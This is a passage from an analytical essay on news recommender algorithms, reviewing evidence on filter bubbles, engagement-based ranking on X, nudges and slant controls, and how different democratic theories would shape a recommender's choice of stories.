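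*What Kind of News Gatekeepers Do We Want Machines to Be?* (Nechushtai and Lewis, 2018) found that Google News recommended nearly the same stories to liberals and conservatives. During the 2016 campaign, 168 people searched Google News for Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump from their own accounts and reported the first five stories. The accounts carried whatever Google had learned about their owners, so years of partisan clicks had apparently made little difference. Two exploratory studies published around the same time also found that personalisation had only small effects on what Google News showed. A later experiment, *No Filter Bubbles?*, compared personalised and non-personalised profiles on several news aggregators and estimated that personalisation changed the diversity of the news by 8 to 12 per cent.

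Those tests recorded what people were offered, while Ronald Robertson and colleagues (2023) also recorded what people chose, in *Users Choose to Engage with More Partisan News than They Are Exposed to on Google Search*. Volunteers installed browser software around the American elections of 2018 and 2020, which logged their search results, the results they clicked on and the other sites they visited. In both years, people's own choices narrowed their news more than Google Search did. They chose news that matched their politics more closely than the results Google had shown them, and they chose more unreliable news than it had shown them.

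Search may be an easy case, however, because people who type a query have already said what they want, while a feed's software must infer it from past behaviour. Ludwig, Müller and colleagues conclude that the evidence since Pariser's book challenges the idea that recommenders mostly create uniform opinion environments. That is a fair summary for search and aggregators, but most of the studies behind it are several years old and cover services that personalised very little.

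*Negativity Biases Online* (Noh and Soroka, 2025) analysed six months of data on roughly 25,000 users of SmartNews, a personalised news app with about 10 million American users in 2022. The data included every story in their feeds and whether they opened it. Some people consistently preferred negative news, and their feeds reflected that preference. This is direct evidence from a working news service for the half of the loop in which readers' lasting preferences shape what the app offers them. The study concerned negative rather than partisan news, but an algorithm that can learn a preference for negative news from clicks could presumably learn one for left-leaning or right-leaning news in the same way.

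### Learning from anger

Social media feeds learn from likes, reposts and replies as well as clicks, and people often reply to posts they hate. A feed that counts an angry reply as a sign of interest will show more posts like the one that provoked it. As the user keeps replying, the feed fills with posts they object to, which is nearly the opposite of a filter bubble.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each of 806 users in February 2023 with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The latest tweets served as a baseline because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any system. The algorithm showed more emotional tweets and more hostility towards the other political side than this baseline. Users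 did not prefer the political tweets it picked.

Milli and colleagues then ranked the same tweets by whether users said they wanted to see more like them. This reduced the anger and hostility that ranking by users' reactions can amplify, but it may also have made the feed more one-sided by showing people more tweets they agreed with.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (August 2026), *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) let the researchers collect their feeds and filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post. This let the researchers compare each person's values with those expressed in posts from the accounts they followed, and in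 the subset of those posts that the algorithm promoted.

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values (an average rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). But the values the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own, so it tended to favour posts that clashed with their values. The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a repeat of the study, it was −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans.

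Epstein and colleagues think that replies are the main reason. The posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values well, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of these actions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a reply counted 27 times as much as any other action, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total weight.

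The explanation is plausible, but this part of the evidence is thin. The behavioral data covered 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 users, of which only about 65 would be replies. Epstein and colleagues also observed the feeds without changing them, and they say an experiment must still test whether replies cause the mismatch. The reason for the gap between the parties is also unknown. Epstein told Gault (2026), in an interview for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, that X may have more right-wing content, or that Democrats may be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with.

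X may also have changed since 2024. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the platform had cut its recommendations of such posts by an order of magnitude, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026). The report gives no data to support the claim.

Giving replies less weight might not solve the problem. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio mathematically modelled the loop between users' behaviour and ranking, and found that giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation.

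### When writers learn too

The feedback between recommender and reader described so far assumes a fixed supply of articles, but journalists, politicians and other people who post can also see what gets attention. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages and people learn from it what spreads, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. Even someone who never uses a personalised feed would then read news partly shaped by ranking.

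There is good evidence that partisan attacks bring politicians more attention. *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) reports on an analysis of millions of posts by members of Congress, in which attacks on the other party got far more engagement than posts about legislative achievements. A politician who wants attention therefore has a reason to attack more often. The analysis doesn't establish how many politicians have changed what they write as a result, or how much of the extra engagement comes from the ranking rather than the audience.

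Munger, a political scientist, argues that the largest effect of social media by far is the audience's influence on producers, and that experiments on individual users look for effects in the wrong place. This is a reasonable objection to the usual experiment, which gives some users a ranked feed and others a chronological one. Both groups read posts by people who have already learned what the ranking rewards, so comparing the groups can't detect the audience's influence on producers. But the difficulty of measuring an effect isn't evidence that it is large, and Clementson's article is a commentary rather than a new study.

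Publishers also catered to their audiences' preferences long before feeds existed, as the newspapers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's study did. A recommender gives publishers faster and more detailed information about demand, and its recommendations affect what that demand appears to be.

If the supply does respond, the ranking bias measured in an audit can be too low. Suppose a pool of 100 stories is evenly split and a recommender shows seven from the left and three from the right. The supply bias is 0 and the output bias is −0.4, so the ranking adds −0.4. Publishers then respond to which stories get readers, and the next pool has 60 from the left and 40 from the right. If the recommender still shows seven from the left and three from the right, the supply bias is now −0.2 and the ranking bias is only −0.2. The recommender appears half as biased, although readers see the same split and its earlier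 choices caused the change in the pool.

### Readers or ranking?

How much of the narrowing comes from readers' choices and how much from ranking depends on the service. On Google Search and Google News, readers' choices seem to account for most of it. On a newspaper's own site, neither may narrow the news much, because editors can limit personalisation, as at Aftenposten, and the homepage readers Braghieri and colleagues studied differed little by party.

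Facebook is one of the few places where researchers have measured the effects of both ranking and users' own clicks. In the 2015 study that scored articles by who shared them, Bakshy and colleagues estimated that, among stories shared by friends, ranking made conservatives about 5 per cent less likely to see news from the other side than news from their own, and liberals about 8 per cent less likely. Users' clicks then reduced the share of opposing news by a further 17 per cent for conservatives and 6 per cent for liberals. Clicks therefore had a larger effect than ranking for conservatives but a slightly smaller one for liberals. Both effects were modest, and Facebook has changed its ranking many times since.

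On X, the ranking plays a larger part, but it seems to add hostility and conflict more than agreement. It may also influence choices that researchers usually attribute to users, such as which accounts to follow. In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one began to follow more conservative activists, and kept following them after switching back. An audit that treats follows as users' own free choices would miss this effect.

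Personalised news apps are the hardest to judge. The simulations probably describe them better than they describe X, because the apps have no angry replies to learn from, and Noh and Soroka's results suggest that the apps do pick up readers' habits. But nobody seems to have published the same comparison for political slant, scoring every article in the feed and every article the reader opened.

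## Does respecting users mean giving them the slant they choose?

Even if a company could predict each reader's political tastes perfectly, it would still have to decide whether to cater to them. Many people think it should, because readers are adults and their politics are their own business. This argument from autonomy is stronger for some kinds of choice than for others.

### The argument from autonomy

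Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Adults are entitled to choose which political news they read.
2. A preference for one side's news can be a considered commitment rather than a mistake.
3. Giving readers less of the slant they prefer, for their own good, is paternalism.
4. Paternalism towards competent adults is wrong unless their choices seriously harm other people.
5. Therefore, a recommender should give readers the slant they choose.

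Suppose a trade union organiser reads only three left-leaning outlets. She heard the case against wealth taxes years ago and rejected it. She has half an hour a day for news, and her job requires her to know what her own side is thinking. If a recommender's designers slip right-leaning editorials into her feed to broaden her mind, they are assuming she hasn't thought about her politics, when she has probably thought about them more than most people.

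However, this argument rules out only correcting readers for their own good. Someone might want the organiser to see right-leaning articles because democracy needs citizens who understand each other. That isn't paternalistic, since the benefit would go mainly to other people, but it still needs its own defence.

Her right to read left-leaning news is also mainly a right not to be stopped from reading it. It doesn't obviously oblige Google to put that news at the top of her screen, any more than a newsagent has to display her favourite magazine in the window. Her claim is stronger if an app has promised her a personal selection and quietly holds some of it back, or if so few apps carry the news that she can't easily go elsewhere.

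The biggest difficulty is knowing what readers have chosen. The organiser chose her three outlets deliberately, but a recommender usually has to infer readers' preferences from their clicks.

### Crisps and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The host can't tell what the guest wants just by watching the bowl, because the guest may have loved the crisps or may have been hoping somebody would take them away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill.

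In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, which happens with probability p, the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the forward-looking self decides whether to stay. At some point that self has had enough and gets nothing from further items, but the user leaves only when an item comes along that fails to tempt the impulsive self. If the forward-looking self wants n items on average, the value of a visit is

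value = n × (v − w) − w × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here v is the value of an item the user wants, w is the value of spending the same time on something else, and p ÷ (1 − p) is the average number of unwanted items. The table uses v = 1.5 and w = 1.

| Articles on offer | p | Wanted | Read | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
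| More worthwhile | 0.5 | 13 | 14 | 5.5 |
| More tempting still | 0.9 | 10 | 19 | −4 |

The second and third selections both raise reading from 11 articles to 14, so a company that counted articles would think them equally good, even though one makes the reader worse off and the other better off. With the last selection, a visit would do the reader more harm than good, so the forward-looking self would stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. The platform in their model aims to make users happy and goes wrong only by assuming that people want whatever they consume.

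This is a serious objection to treating clicks as choices, but the model doesn't imply that partisan news is something readers click on impulsively but don't really want. They might click on an angry headline about the other party that way and still, on reflection, want to read a long essay in a socialist magazine. A defender of the autonomy argument can therefore accept the objection and say that recommenders should ask readers what they want. Asking wouldn't necessarily make lists more balanced, and it may have made them less balanced in Milli and colleagues' test on Twitter.

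A defender could also question whether the forward-looking self's preferences should always take priority. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model, rather than show, that these are the person's real preferences. Someone who tells a pollster that they want balanced news and then reads only one side may lack willpower, or may just have given an answer that sounded respectable.

### What readers say they want

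Readers often say they value diversity and shared news, but surveys rarely measure their views on political slant directly. *Interested in Diversity* (Bodó and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,556 Dutch adults in autumn 2015. Respondents mostly agreed that there is some news everybody should know about (an average of 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7). They were also more willing to accept personalised news if they expected it to give them more diversity.

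That second result is weaker than it sounds. Each extra point of expected diversity was associated with only about a tenth of a point more acceptance, and the whole model explained about 15 per cent of the differences in acceptance between people. The survey also asked whether personalised news would cover "fewer or more topics", and a reader could welcome more topics while still wanting only one side's account of each.

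The link between expected diversity and acceptance seemed to depend on how confident people felt about politics. Among those with little confidence, expecting diversity made no difference to acceptance, although this contrast was only marginally significant. The researchers also identified a group, 22 per cent of the sample, that relied heavily on social media for news. This group was the youngest, expected the least diversity from personalised news and cared least about seeing the same news as everyone else. Bodó and colleagues see it as a strong case for public policy intervention. A defender of the autonomy argument would reply that these people have asked for diversity least.

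In more recent polling on control over the feed, YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that 46 per cent of Americans prefer a chronological feed and 26 per cent an algorithmic one. Among the heaviest users, 38 per cent prefer chronological order and 44 per cent the algorithm. The results suggest that many people don't want a company to decide the order for them. They don't show that most people want balance, because a chronological feed is as one-sided as the accounts a person follows. *Opportunity structures for user acceptance of news recommender systems* also found critical views of news recommenders in every country it covered.

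### Where a preference comes from

Heavy users' liking for algorithms is another problem for the autonomy argument. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), which covered a YouGov poll on this question in August, suggests that the most frequent users get used to the algorithm and come to like it. If so, a company that gives them what they prefer is partly serving a preference it helped create. The same could be true of slant, since X's algorithmic feed seems to have had a lasting effect on which accounts people follow.

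The poll can't establish that heavy users adapted to algorithmic feeds, since people who already liked them may use social media more. Bodó and colleagues faced the same uncertainty when they found that people who liked getting news from social media were also keener on personalisation. They think experience shapes this attitude, because most people first encountered personalised news on Facebook and similar sites, but their survey couldn't test this.

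Even where a system did shape a preference, the reader can answer that something shapes every preference. The organiser may owe her politics to her parents and her first employer, and nobody thinks this entitles a company to correct her views. *Are we human, or are we users?* (Reuver, Mattis et al., 2021) describes autonomy as the capacity to think critically about one's preferences, values and options, and so make decisions that one can consider one's own. On this view, the origin of a preference matters less than whether the person would stand by it after learning where it came from. The organiser would probably stand by her politics, but someone who discovered that an app had inferred a dislike of immigration from three careless clicks might not stand by that preference.

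Critics also say that people can't choose a slant freely if they don't know what else is on offer. That seems right, but they don't need to know much. A reader can know that conservative newspapers exist without finishing one every week. Many readers don't know whether their own list is slanted, though, because a personalised page looks much the same either way. The remedy would be to show them its slant and let them change it.

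### Sliders for slant

Liu and colleagues tested this remedy in their 2024 study. Between September and December 2021, they recruited Americans who had voted in 2020 and could answer basic political questions. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 102 participants in two groups of 51.

All participants first gave their opinions on 11 topics, such as whether abortion should be legal in most cases, and said how much each topic interested them. The recommender used these answers to build a starting list. It ranked articles by

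score = 0.4 × predicted approval + 0.3 × match with interests + 0.3 × match with opinions

where the predicted approval came from the words in each article. Participants then read one article at a time and voted it up or down, or skipped it, until they had cast 30 votes. This took about an hour, and the model updated after every vote.

One group could only vote, while the other also had a page with two sliders for each topic, one for its political slant and one for how often it appeared. The sliders showed the current values for the top 200 articles in the reader's ranking, and moving one changed the ranking immediately. Participants in this second group could open the page whenever they liked, and the system also took them there after every five votes or three down-votes in a row.

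By the end, the average extremeness of the top 200 articles, on the scale from 0 to 2, had fallen by 0.20 in the group with sliders and by 0.08 in the group that could only vote. The second change was small enough to be due to chance. The table shows that the effect depended on where readers started. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the sliders had no effect.

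| Starting list | Change with sliders | Difference from voting only | p-value of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least extreme third | +0.15 | +0.28 | 0.034 |
| Middle third | −0.43 | −0.31 | 0.023 |
| Most extreme third | −0.40 | −0.39 | 0.024 |
| Everyone | −0.20 | −0.12 | 0.103 |

Readers who began with moderate lists moved them towards the extremes, and the others moved theirs towards moderation. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be looking for a "sweet spot" in between, but the evidence is tentative. The rise of 0.15 is statistically significant only in comparison with the voting group. None of the differences between the groups meets the researchers' stricter threshold of 0.0125, which allows for four tests on each measure (one for everyone and one for each third).

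Diversity, measured by entropy, fell by 0.17 with sliders and by 0.16 without them. Both falls are too large to put down to chance, but they are nearly equal, so they don't show that readers who have control choose less diversity. The sliders also didn't let readers ask for both sides of an issue. A reader could ask for left-leaning articles on abortion and right-leaning ones on taxes, but not for a mixture of the two on taxes. Liu and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest a richer design, although they worry that it would overwhelm people.

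The results are awkward for anyone who infers the news people want from the opinions they hold. The starting lists came from readers' own views on the issues, and most readers who were able to change their lists made them less extreme. Agreeing strongly that abortion should be legal is apparently not the same as wanting to read about it only in the most liberal outlets. (The slant scores were AllSides outlet labels, so the participants may have been reacting to differences in style as well as politics.)

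At the end of the session, both groups agreed that they had seen diverse political perspectives. The researchers then showed the voting group a chart showing the slant of the articles they had read and asked again, and agreement dropped substantially. This supports the view that people don't know how one-sided their lists are. The group with sliders felt better informed about how recommenders work but enjoyed the experience less, perhaps because the controls were tiring or because they led to less agreeable articles.

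### Between serving and correcting

Many people will never use a slider, so some researchers prefer to nudge readers by changing how the news is presented. A nudge makes people more likely to choose one option without forbidding the others. In the usual example, a cafeteria puts fruit within easy reach and leaves the cake further back. Similarly, a news app can move an article from the other political side higher up the page.

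Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions and receive information without interference by public authorities. Arguably, it also obliges states to make sure that people can find a range of views online. A government that takes both duties seriously can't force anyone to read anything, but it could support recommenders that nudge people towards diverse reading, or ones that only offer tools for finding it. Nudging probably does more to reduce selective exposure, since it also reaches people who would never look for the tools, but tools leave readers freer. Either approach could satisfy Article 10, so the law permits nudges without requiring them. *Making Media Pluralism Work in the Age of Algorithms* (Reviglio, 2025) explains that some campaigners want users to be able to choose the whole ranking algorithm.

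The right strength for a nudge may depend on the reader. Reuver and colleagues propose that a recommender estimate each person's "latitude of diversity", or how much diversity that person will accept, and pick articles from its edges. They argue that an extremist would ignore a moderate article or be enraged by it, so a slightly less extreme one is more likely to work. On the scale from −2 to +2, a reader at −1.5 who tolerates a distance of 0.5 would get some articles at −1. A reader at 0 who tolerates 1.5 would get articles from −1.5 to +1.5. This example is simplified, since the proposal compares the meaning of texts in many dimensions, not just left and right.

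Some evidence supports taking readers' tolerance into account. In *Same, Same, but Different*, Tintarev, Sullivan and colleagues (2018) got good results from offline tests of a method for diversifying news, but their user study showed that they also needed to address whether people would accept it. Bodó and colleagues cite an experiment in which a quarter of the participants sought out diversity and valued news that challenged their views.

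But under this proposal the people with the narrowest views get the least diversity, and they are presumably the people its supporters most want to reach. A reader's latitude is also hard to measure, because someone who never clicks on conservative articles may dislike them or may never have seen a good one. Reuver and colleagues leave open whether a recommender should deliberately widen that latitude over time. Doing so would shape readers' preferences, which is what critics of partisan feeds object to.

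### Labels and positions

Whether a nudge is acceptable matters only if it has an effect, and experiments suggest that an article's position has a far larger effect than a label on it. *Nudging News Engagement* (Mattis, 2025) includes an experiment in which 580 Dutch speakers each chose an article four times from a page of four. One article was about current affairs and the others covered sport, finance and entertainment. In three of the four rounds, the current affairs article had a red ribbon. The three ribbons carried the words "Most read", a claim that 85 per cent of readers found the article important to know about, and a claim that reading it makes you a better-informed citizen.

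The ribbons raised the odds of choosing the article by an estimated 21 to 27 per cent, but none of these effects was statistically significant. Position had a clear effect, with each step down the page cutting an article's odds by about 24 per cent on average. People were almost twice as likely to choose the top article as the lower ones.

Many participants hardly noticed the ribbons, and only 13 per cent could later pick out the wording of all three. Among the 326 people who remembered them reasonably well, the ribbon that mentioned 85 per cent of readers did have an effect, although those people may have been more attentive from the start. In separate interviews with 13 readers, opinions of the citizenship ribbon ranged from "interesting" to "patronizing", and one reader thought the ribbons looked like advertisements.

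This experiment steered people towards current affairs, not towards the other political side. *Understanding How News Recommender Systems Influence Selective Exposure* reports a preregistered experiment that is more relevant to slant. Large articles at the top of the page attracted more readers when they matched the readers' views, and small ones at the bottom attracted fewer even when they did. A recommender could therefore weaken or strengthen selective exposure through its layout.

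The effects also occur outside the laboratory. In *Nudges for news recommenders* (2025), people in the United Kingdom used a news app for seven days. Placing environmental articles prominently and highlighting them led people to choose them more often, spend longer on them and remember more of their content, without making users less satisfied. Rewriting the articles in simpler language had no significant effect.

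Nudges have modest effects. Mattis gives the example of a nudge that makes someone 1.5 times as likely to click on an article, raising a 10 per cent chance to 15 per cent, and notes that small effects may add up over time. According to VU Amsterdam's *Smart nudges in digital news environments can direct news consumption* (2025), nudges other than changes to a site's structure work especially well when they fit a user's preferences. This makes manipulation less of a worry, but it also means labels will have little effect on readers who don't want the other side's news.

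### When a nudge is acceptable

Some critics think that nudges are manipulative by nature. *Judging Nudging* (2017), which is about health, argues that they needn't be, that even a manipulative nudge can sometimes protect a person's autonomy, and that citizens can authorise nudges through genuinely democratic decisions. The last point applies less well to political news because a governing party may gain votes from the articles people read, whereas voters who approve of putting fruit at the front of the cafeteria gain nothing when other people eat it.

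A news nudge is easier to defend if the company is open about it. Reuver and colleagues argue that readers who know how a news site tries to steer them can take this into account when deciding whether and how to use it. But the nudge that worked in the experiments was moving an article up the page, which readers can't detect from the page itself, whereas they can see a ribbon and disregard it. An app could still explain its policy in a sentence, such as that one of the top five political articles will always come from outlets the reader seldom opens. The Dutch experiment didn't test whether moving articles up would have the same effect after such an explanation.

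Readers also need an easy way to turn off a nudge. If few readers scroll far down, moving an article to twentieth place hides it from most of them, even though it is still on the page. A fairer test of whether they have a choice is whether a reader who dislikes the nudge can switch it off in a few seconds and get the old list back. Reuver and colleagues like the idea of letting users see and adjust their own latitude of diversity, but concede that it might be "counter-productive" for getting people to engage with views they dislike. It is hard to say a nudge respects readers' choices if it works only while they can't find the switch.

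It also matters whose goals the nudge serves. A company that profiles how much disagreement a reader will tolerate could also use the profile to sell advertising or promote a candidate, and the reader would have no way of knowing. Many Americans already distrust the organizations likely to do the nudging. *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports that about seven in ten think social media companies have too much power in politics, and 55 per cent think the same of news outlets.

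These conditions apply equally to a recommender that gives readers more of their own side, because it also has to choose what goes at the top of the page, and that steers people just as a diversity nudge does. If the union organiser picks "mostly left-leaning" from a menu and can change it later, she has chosen her slant, and a company that respects her should provide it. But if the company infers that slant from her clicks without telling her, and uses it to keep her reading, it can't justify this by appealing to her autonomy.

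## What is exposure to diverse viewpoints for?

Anyone who nudges readers towards other views needs a reason, and that reason affects what readers should see. A summary of each party's position may be enough to help people vote, but making them more tolerant of a minority may require stories about that minority's daily life. *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* (Vrijenhoek, 2026) therefore treats diversity as a means to democratic goals. How much diversity a recommender needs, and what kind, depends on the role news should play in society.

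Theories of democracy disagree about what exposure to diverse viewpoints is for. *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) uses these theories to describe liberal, participatory and deliberative recommenders and, more briefly, a critical one. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (Sax, 2022) argues for adding agonism, which treats lasting conflict between opponents as a normal part of democracy.

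### Ten stories about an immigration bill

Suppose a government proposes a bill to raise the income immigrants must earn before their spouses and children can join them. Sixty per cent of the public supports the bill and 40 per cent opposes it. The reader is a retired engineer who supports it, mostly reads right-leaning outlets and cares about public spending. The table shows ten stories each kind of recommender might give him. None of the theories specifies numbers, so the counts only illustrate their priorities.

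| Stories | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical | Agonistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established voices for the bill | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Established voices against it | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both sides in one article | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Background and practical information | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| People the news seldom quotes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Established voices are politicians, commentators and well-known organisations. The last row covers people such as immigrants waiting for their families, or residents of a poor district where many immigrants settle.

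### The liberal recommender

In the liberal model, groups compete for power and citizens choose between them by voting, but citizens don't have to follow politics the rest of the time. The media should tell them what the parties promise before an election and warn them of crises, which the political scientist John Zaller called the "burglar alarm" standard. Otherwise people may read what they like, including celebrity news and cat videos.

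A liberal recommender therefore stays close to the reader's interests. The engineer gets six stories from his own side and three about what the bill would cost. He also gets one story against the bill because it is among the day's most read, and this model lets popular opinions take up more room. The operator must not deliberately exclude an opinion, but it doesn't have to give every opinion an audience. Essential facts about the bill can go on the general front page, outside the recommender.

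Helberger's liberal recommender personalises news as far as the reader wants. It offers settings, a choice of ranking methods and perhaps a way to read anonymously, and it doesn't nudge readers. The campaigners Reviglio describes want a similar choice on social media. In September 2024, more than 60 civil society organisations and academics called for "algorithmic pluralism", a market in ranking systems made by companies, newspapers and other providers.

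Liberals can even defend some filter bubbles. If the engineer reads little except analyses of public spending, he may become an expert, and this model relies on experts to define the issues before others vote on them. But they would object to a filter that readers can't see, to an advertiser or party that influences the ranking, and to a platform that gains too much power over opinion.

### The participatory recommender

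In the participatory model, democracy depends on citizens who take part between elections as well as during them, and who put the common good before their own interests. These citizens need to understand the issues in some depth, so journalists should give them more than they ask for.

The engineer gets four background stories, including one on how family immigration works now and one on how to speak at a public hearing. The established voices split three to two, like public opinion. (Helberger is not consistent about this. The summary of the model calls for proportional representation, but the main discussion says that its supporters value equality over proportionality.)

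Personalisation mostly changes how a story reaches people. Someone who reads only about football might learn of the bill from an interview with a player whose wife could not join him. The tone can be emotional or even activist, because the aim is to get people involved. But Helberger recommends a calmer tone where the aim is tolerance. The recommender succeeds if it mobilises every group in society, including people who usually avoid politics. Because editors decide what everyone should know, they owe the community an explanation of how they choose.

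### The deliberative recommender

Deliberative democrats, many of whom follow the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, think people form their opinions partly through discussion. They want citizens to exchange reasons as equals before they vote. Readers therefore need to read arguments that conflict with their own and be willing to reconsider.

Each side gets two stories, even though more people support the bill than oppose it, because this model is based on equal rather than proportional representation. Three more articles present the arguments side by side, and one covers an immigrant community. The recommender selects calm, impartial articles over provocative ones that focus on a single viewpoint.

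This model relies heavily on personalisation, but uses it to challenge readers. A story adds diversity for the engineer if it contains an argument he hasn't seen, so the recommender needs his reading history and a rough estimate of his views. It might choose an article that opposes the bill on grounds he cares about, such as what the state spends when families live apart. An opponent of the bill would get different articles. *D-RDW* (2025) presents an algorithm as a first working version of this kind of recommender.

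More diversity is not always better, even by deliberative standards. *Refining Deliberative Standards for Online Political Communication* (Stolwijk, Oschatz and colleagues, 2023) points out that the aims of deliberation conflict. Including more opposing voices in a debate may discourage people who dislike confrontation from taking part. Requiring well-supported arguments favours established positions over new ones, whose supporters have had less time to develop them.

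Designers can build a theory of democracy into software without naming it. Balancer, a browser tool, showed people how much of their reading was liberal or conservative and left them to decide what to do about it, which follows the liberal theory of democracy. Voters in Washington State used the website ConsiderIt in 2010 to list points for and against ballot measures, which follows the deliberative theory. Researchers who examined 15 such tools in 2014 found that all followed liberal or deliberative norms and none gave special attention to minority voices.

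### The critical recommender

Critical theorists start from inequality. The political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that when some groups have more wealth and status than others, the "common good" tends to reflect the interests of the dominant ones. People with less power may have to be disruptive to be heard.

Being free to speak doesn't guarantee an audience. *Does Offline Political Segregation Affect the Filter Bubble* found that minorities in the Netherlands and Turkey tweeted roughly the same amount, but in Turkey their tweets failed to reach a significant number of users.

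A critical recommender gives the engineer six stories by or about people the news seldom quotes. It favours personal, emotional and provocative writing and nudges him out of his comfort zone. But it might give an immigrant waiting for her husband, one of the people it is meant to help, mostly stories from families like hers, because, as Helberger notes, a filter bubble can let marginalised people join forces and find the courage to speak out.

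However, somebody has to decide who is marginalised. The immigrants are an obvious choice, but residents of the poor district may also feel that nobody listens to them, and they may support the bill. To check whether it serves minority readers well, a company would also need detailed data about what they read. *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* (2025) warns that these readers' privacy may matter more than the gain in diversity.

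### The agonistic recommender

Sax relies mainly on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argues that some political conflicts have no rational solution because people must choose between values they can't fully reconcile, such as liberty and equality. In the immigration bill, a country's control of its borders conflicts with the wish of families to live together. If parliament finds a compromise and everyone calls it reasonable, Mouffe would say one side has gained the advantage, and calling the result reasonable makes it harder to challenge.

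On this view, democratic politics should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. It should not try to end the conflict between them. The engineer therefore gets three forceful cases for the bill, three against it and three stories from people outside the usual debate, but no articles that propose a compromise.

An agonistic recommender would still exclude some content. Sax would include vaccine sceptics in a debate about the pandemic, but not conspiracy theories that describe people in power as criminals who want to harm the population. By the same reasoning, the recommender would show a column that calls the immigration bill cruel, but not one that calls the bill's supporters traitors with no right to be heard. Sax also warns that a lot of provocative content on one subject, such as immigration, could turn adversaries back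 into enemies. A recommender might one day estimate how much provocation each reader can take before that happens, but in 2022 Sax did not think any method could do this reliably.

Agonists also question the recommender itself, because it gives power to the company that runs it, and the search for better measures of diversity gives that company a reason to collect more data about readers. Outsiders can't easily see whether journalists, engineers or business managers made a decision, so they don't know whom to challenge. More diverse lists would not solve this problem. Van Hurne (2025) has since designed an agonistic interface to help people interpret the conflicting views that news aggregators often blend into one feed.

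Defenders of deliberation reply that Mouffe oversimplifies their position. The media scholar Lincoln Dahlberg argues that a more generous reading of Habermas leaves room for conflict and emotional speech, though he concedes that some of Habermas's writing supports the narrower reading. Mouffe's distinction between adversaries and enemies also seems to require a kind of consensus, about the rules of debate. In practice, deliberative and agonistic lists may differ more in tone and in whether they are designed to find common ground than in which sides they include.

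### An angry article

Suppose a woman writes an angry article about living apart from her husband for three years. The liberal recommender would show it to people who are likely to want it, which probably excludes the engineer. The participatory recommender would use it to get people interested in the bill. The deliberative one might rank a calmer report on how many families the law separates above it. The critical one would put the article at the top. The agonistic one would also recommend it, provided that she attacks the bill's supporters for their ideas and doesn't deny their right to hold them.

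The models therefore contradict each other on tone, because anger strengthens an article meant to mobilise people but weakens one meant to help them weigh reasons. They also differ on whether the woman has a claim to the engineer's attention. A liberal thinks she is entitled to publish but not to be read, while a critical theorist thinks the recommender should make up for the attention she has missed. The engineer's existing interests are a reason to leave her article out of the liberal list, but the deliberative recommender could use his interest in public spending to find a version of her case that he might take seriously.

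A recommender can't satisfy all these aims at once. In a test described in *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), a method that used only people's reading histories scored highest on the liberal model and lowest on the deliberative one. It also scored highest on the critical model, which is hard to reconcile with the theory and suggests the scores don't measure all of it.

None of the models justifies hidden manipulation or the use of clicks as a sufficient measure of success, and none implies that every form of personalisation is bad for democracy.

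### Is being unbiased a goal in any of them?

The models correspond loosely to different baselines for judging a list: the reader's taste in the liberal model, the population in the participatory model (at least in Helberger's summary), and equal space in the deliberative model. But in most of the models, a balanced list matters only for what it achieves. A very one-sided list is acceptable in the liberal model if the reader wants it. In the critical model, a list should favour some voices to offset the attention that others already get. Agonists want opponents to be able to challenge whoever is dominant, which may or may not require equal space.

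The deliberative model comes closest to treating "unbiased" as a goal in its own right, because it asks for equality between the sides and an impartial tone. This equality is still usually a means to something else, such as better decisions or mutual understanding. But Stolwijk and colleagues note that some theorists value reasoned debate for its own sake, and for them giving each side a fair hearing is presumably part of the goal. They would want the engineer to see both cases even if neither changed his mind.

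### Choosing a model is a political choice

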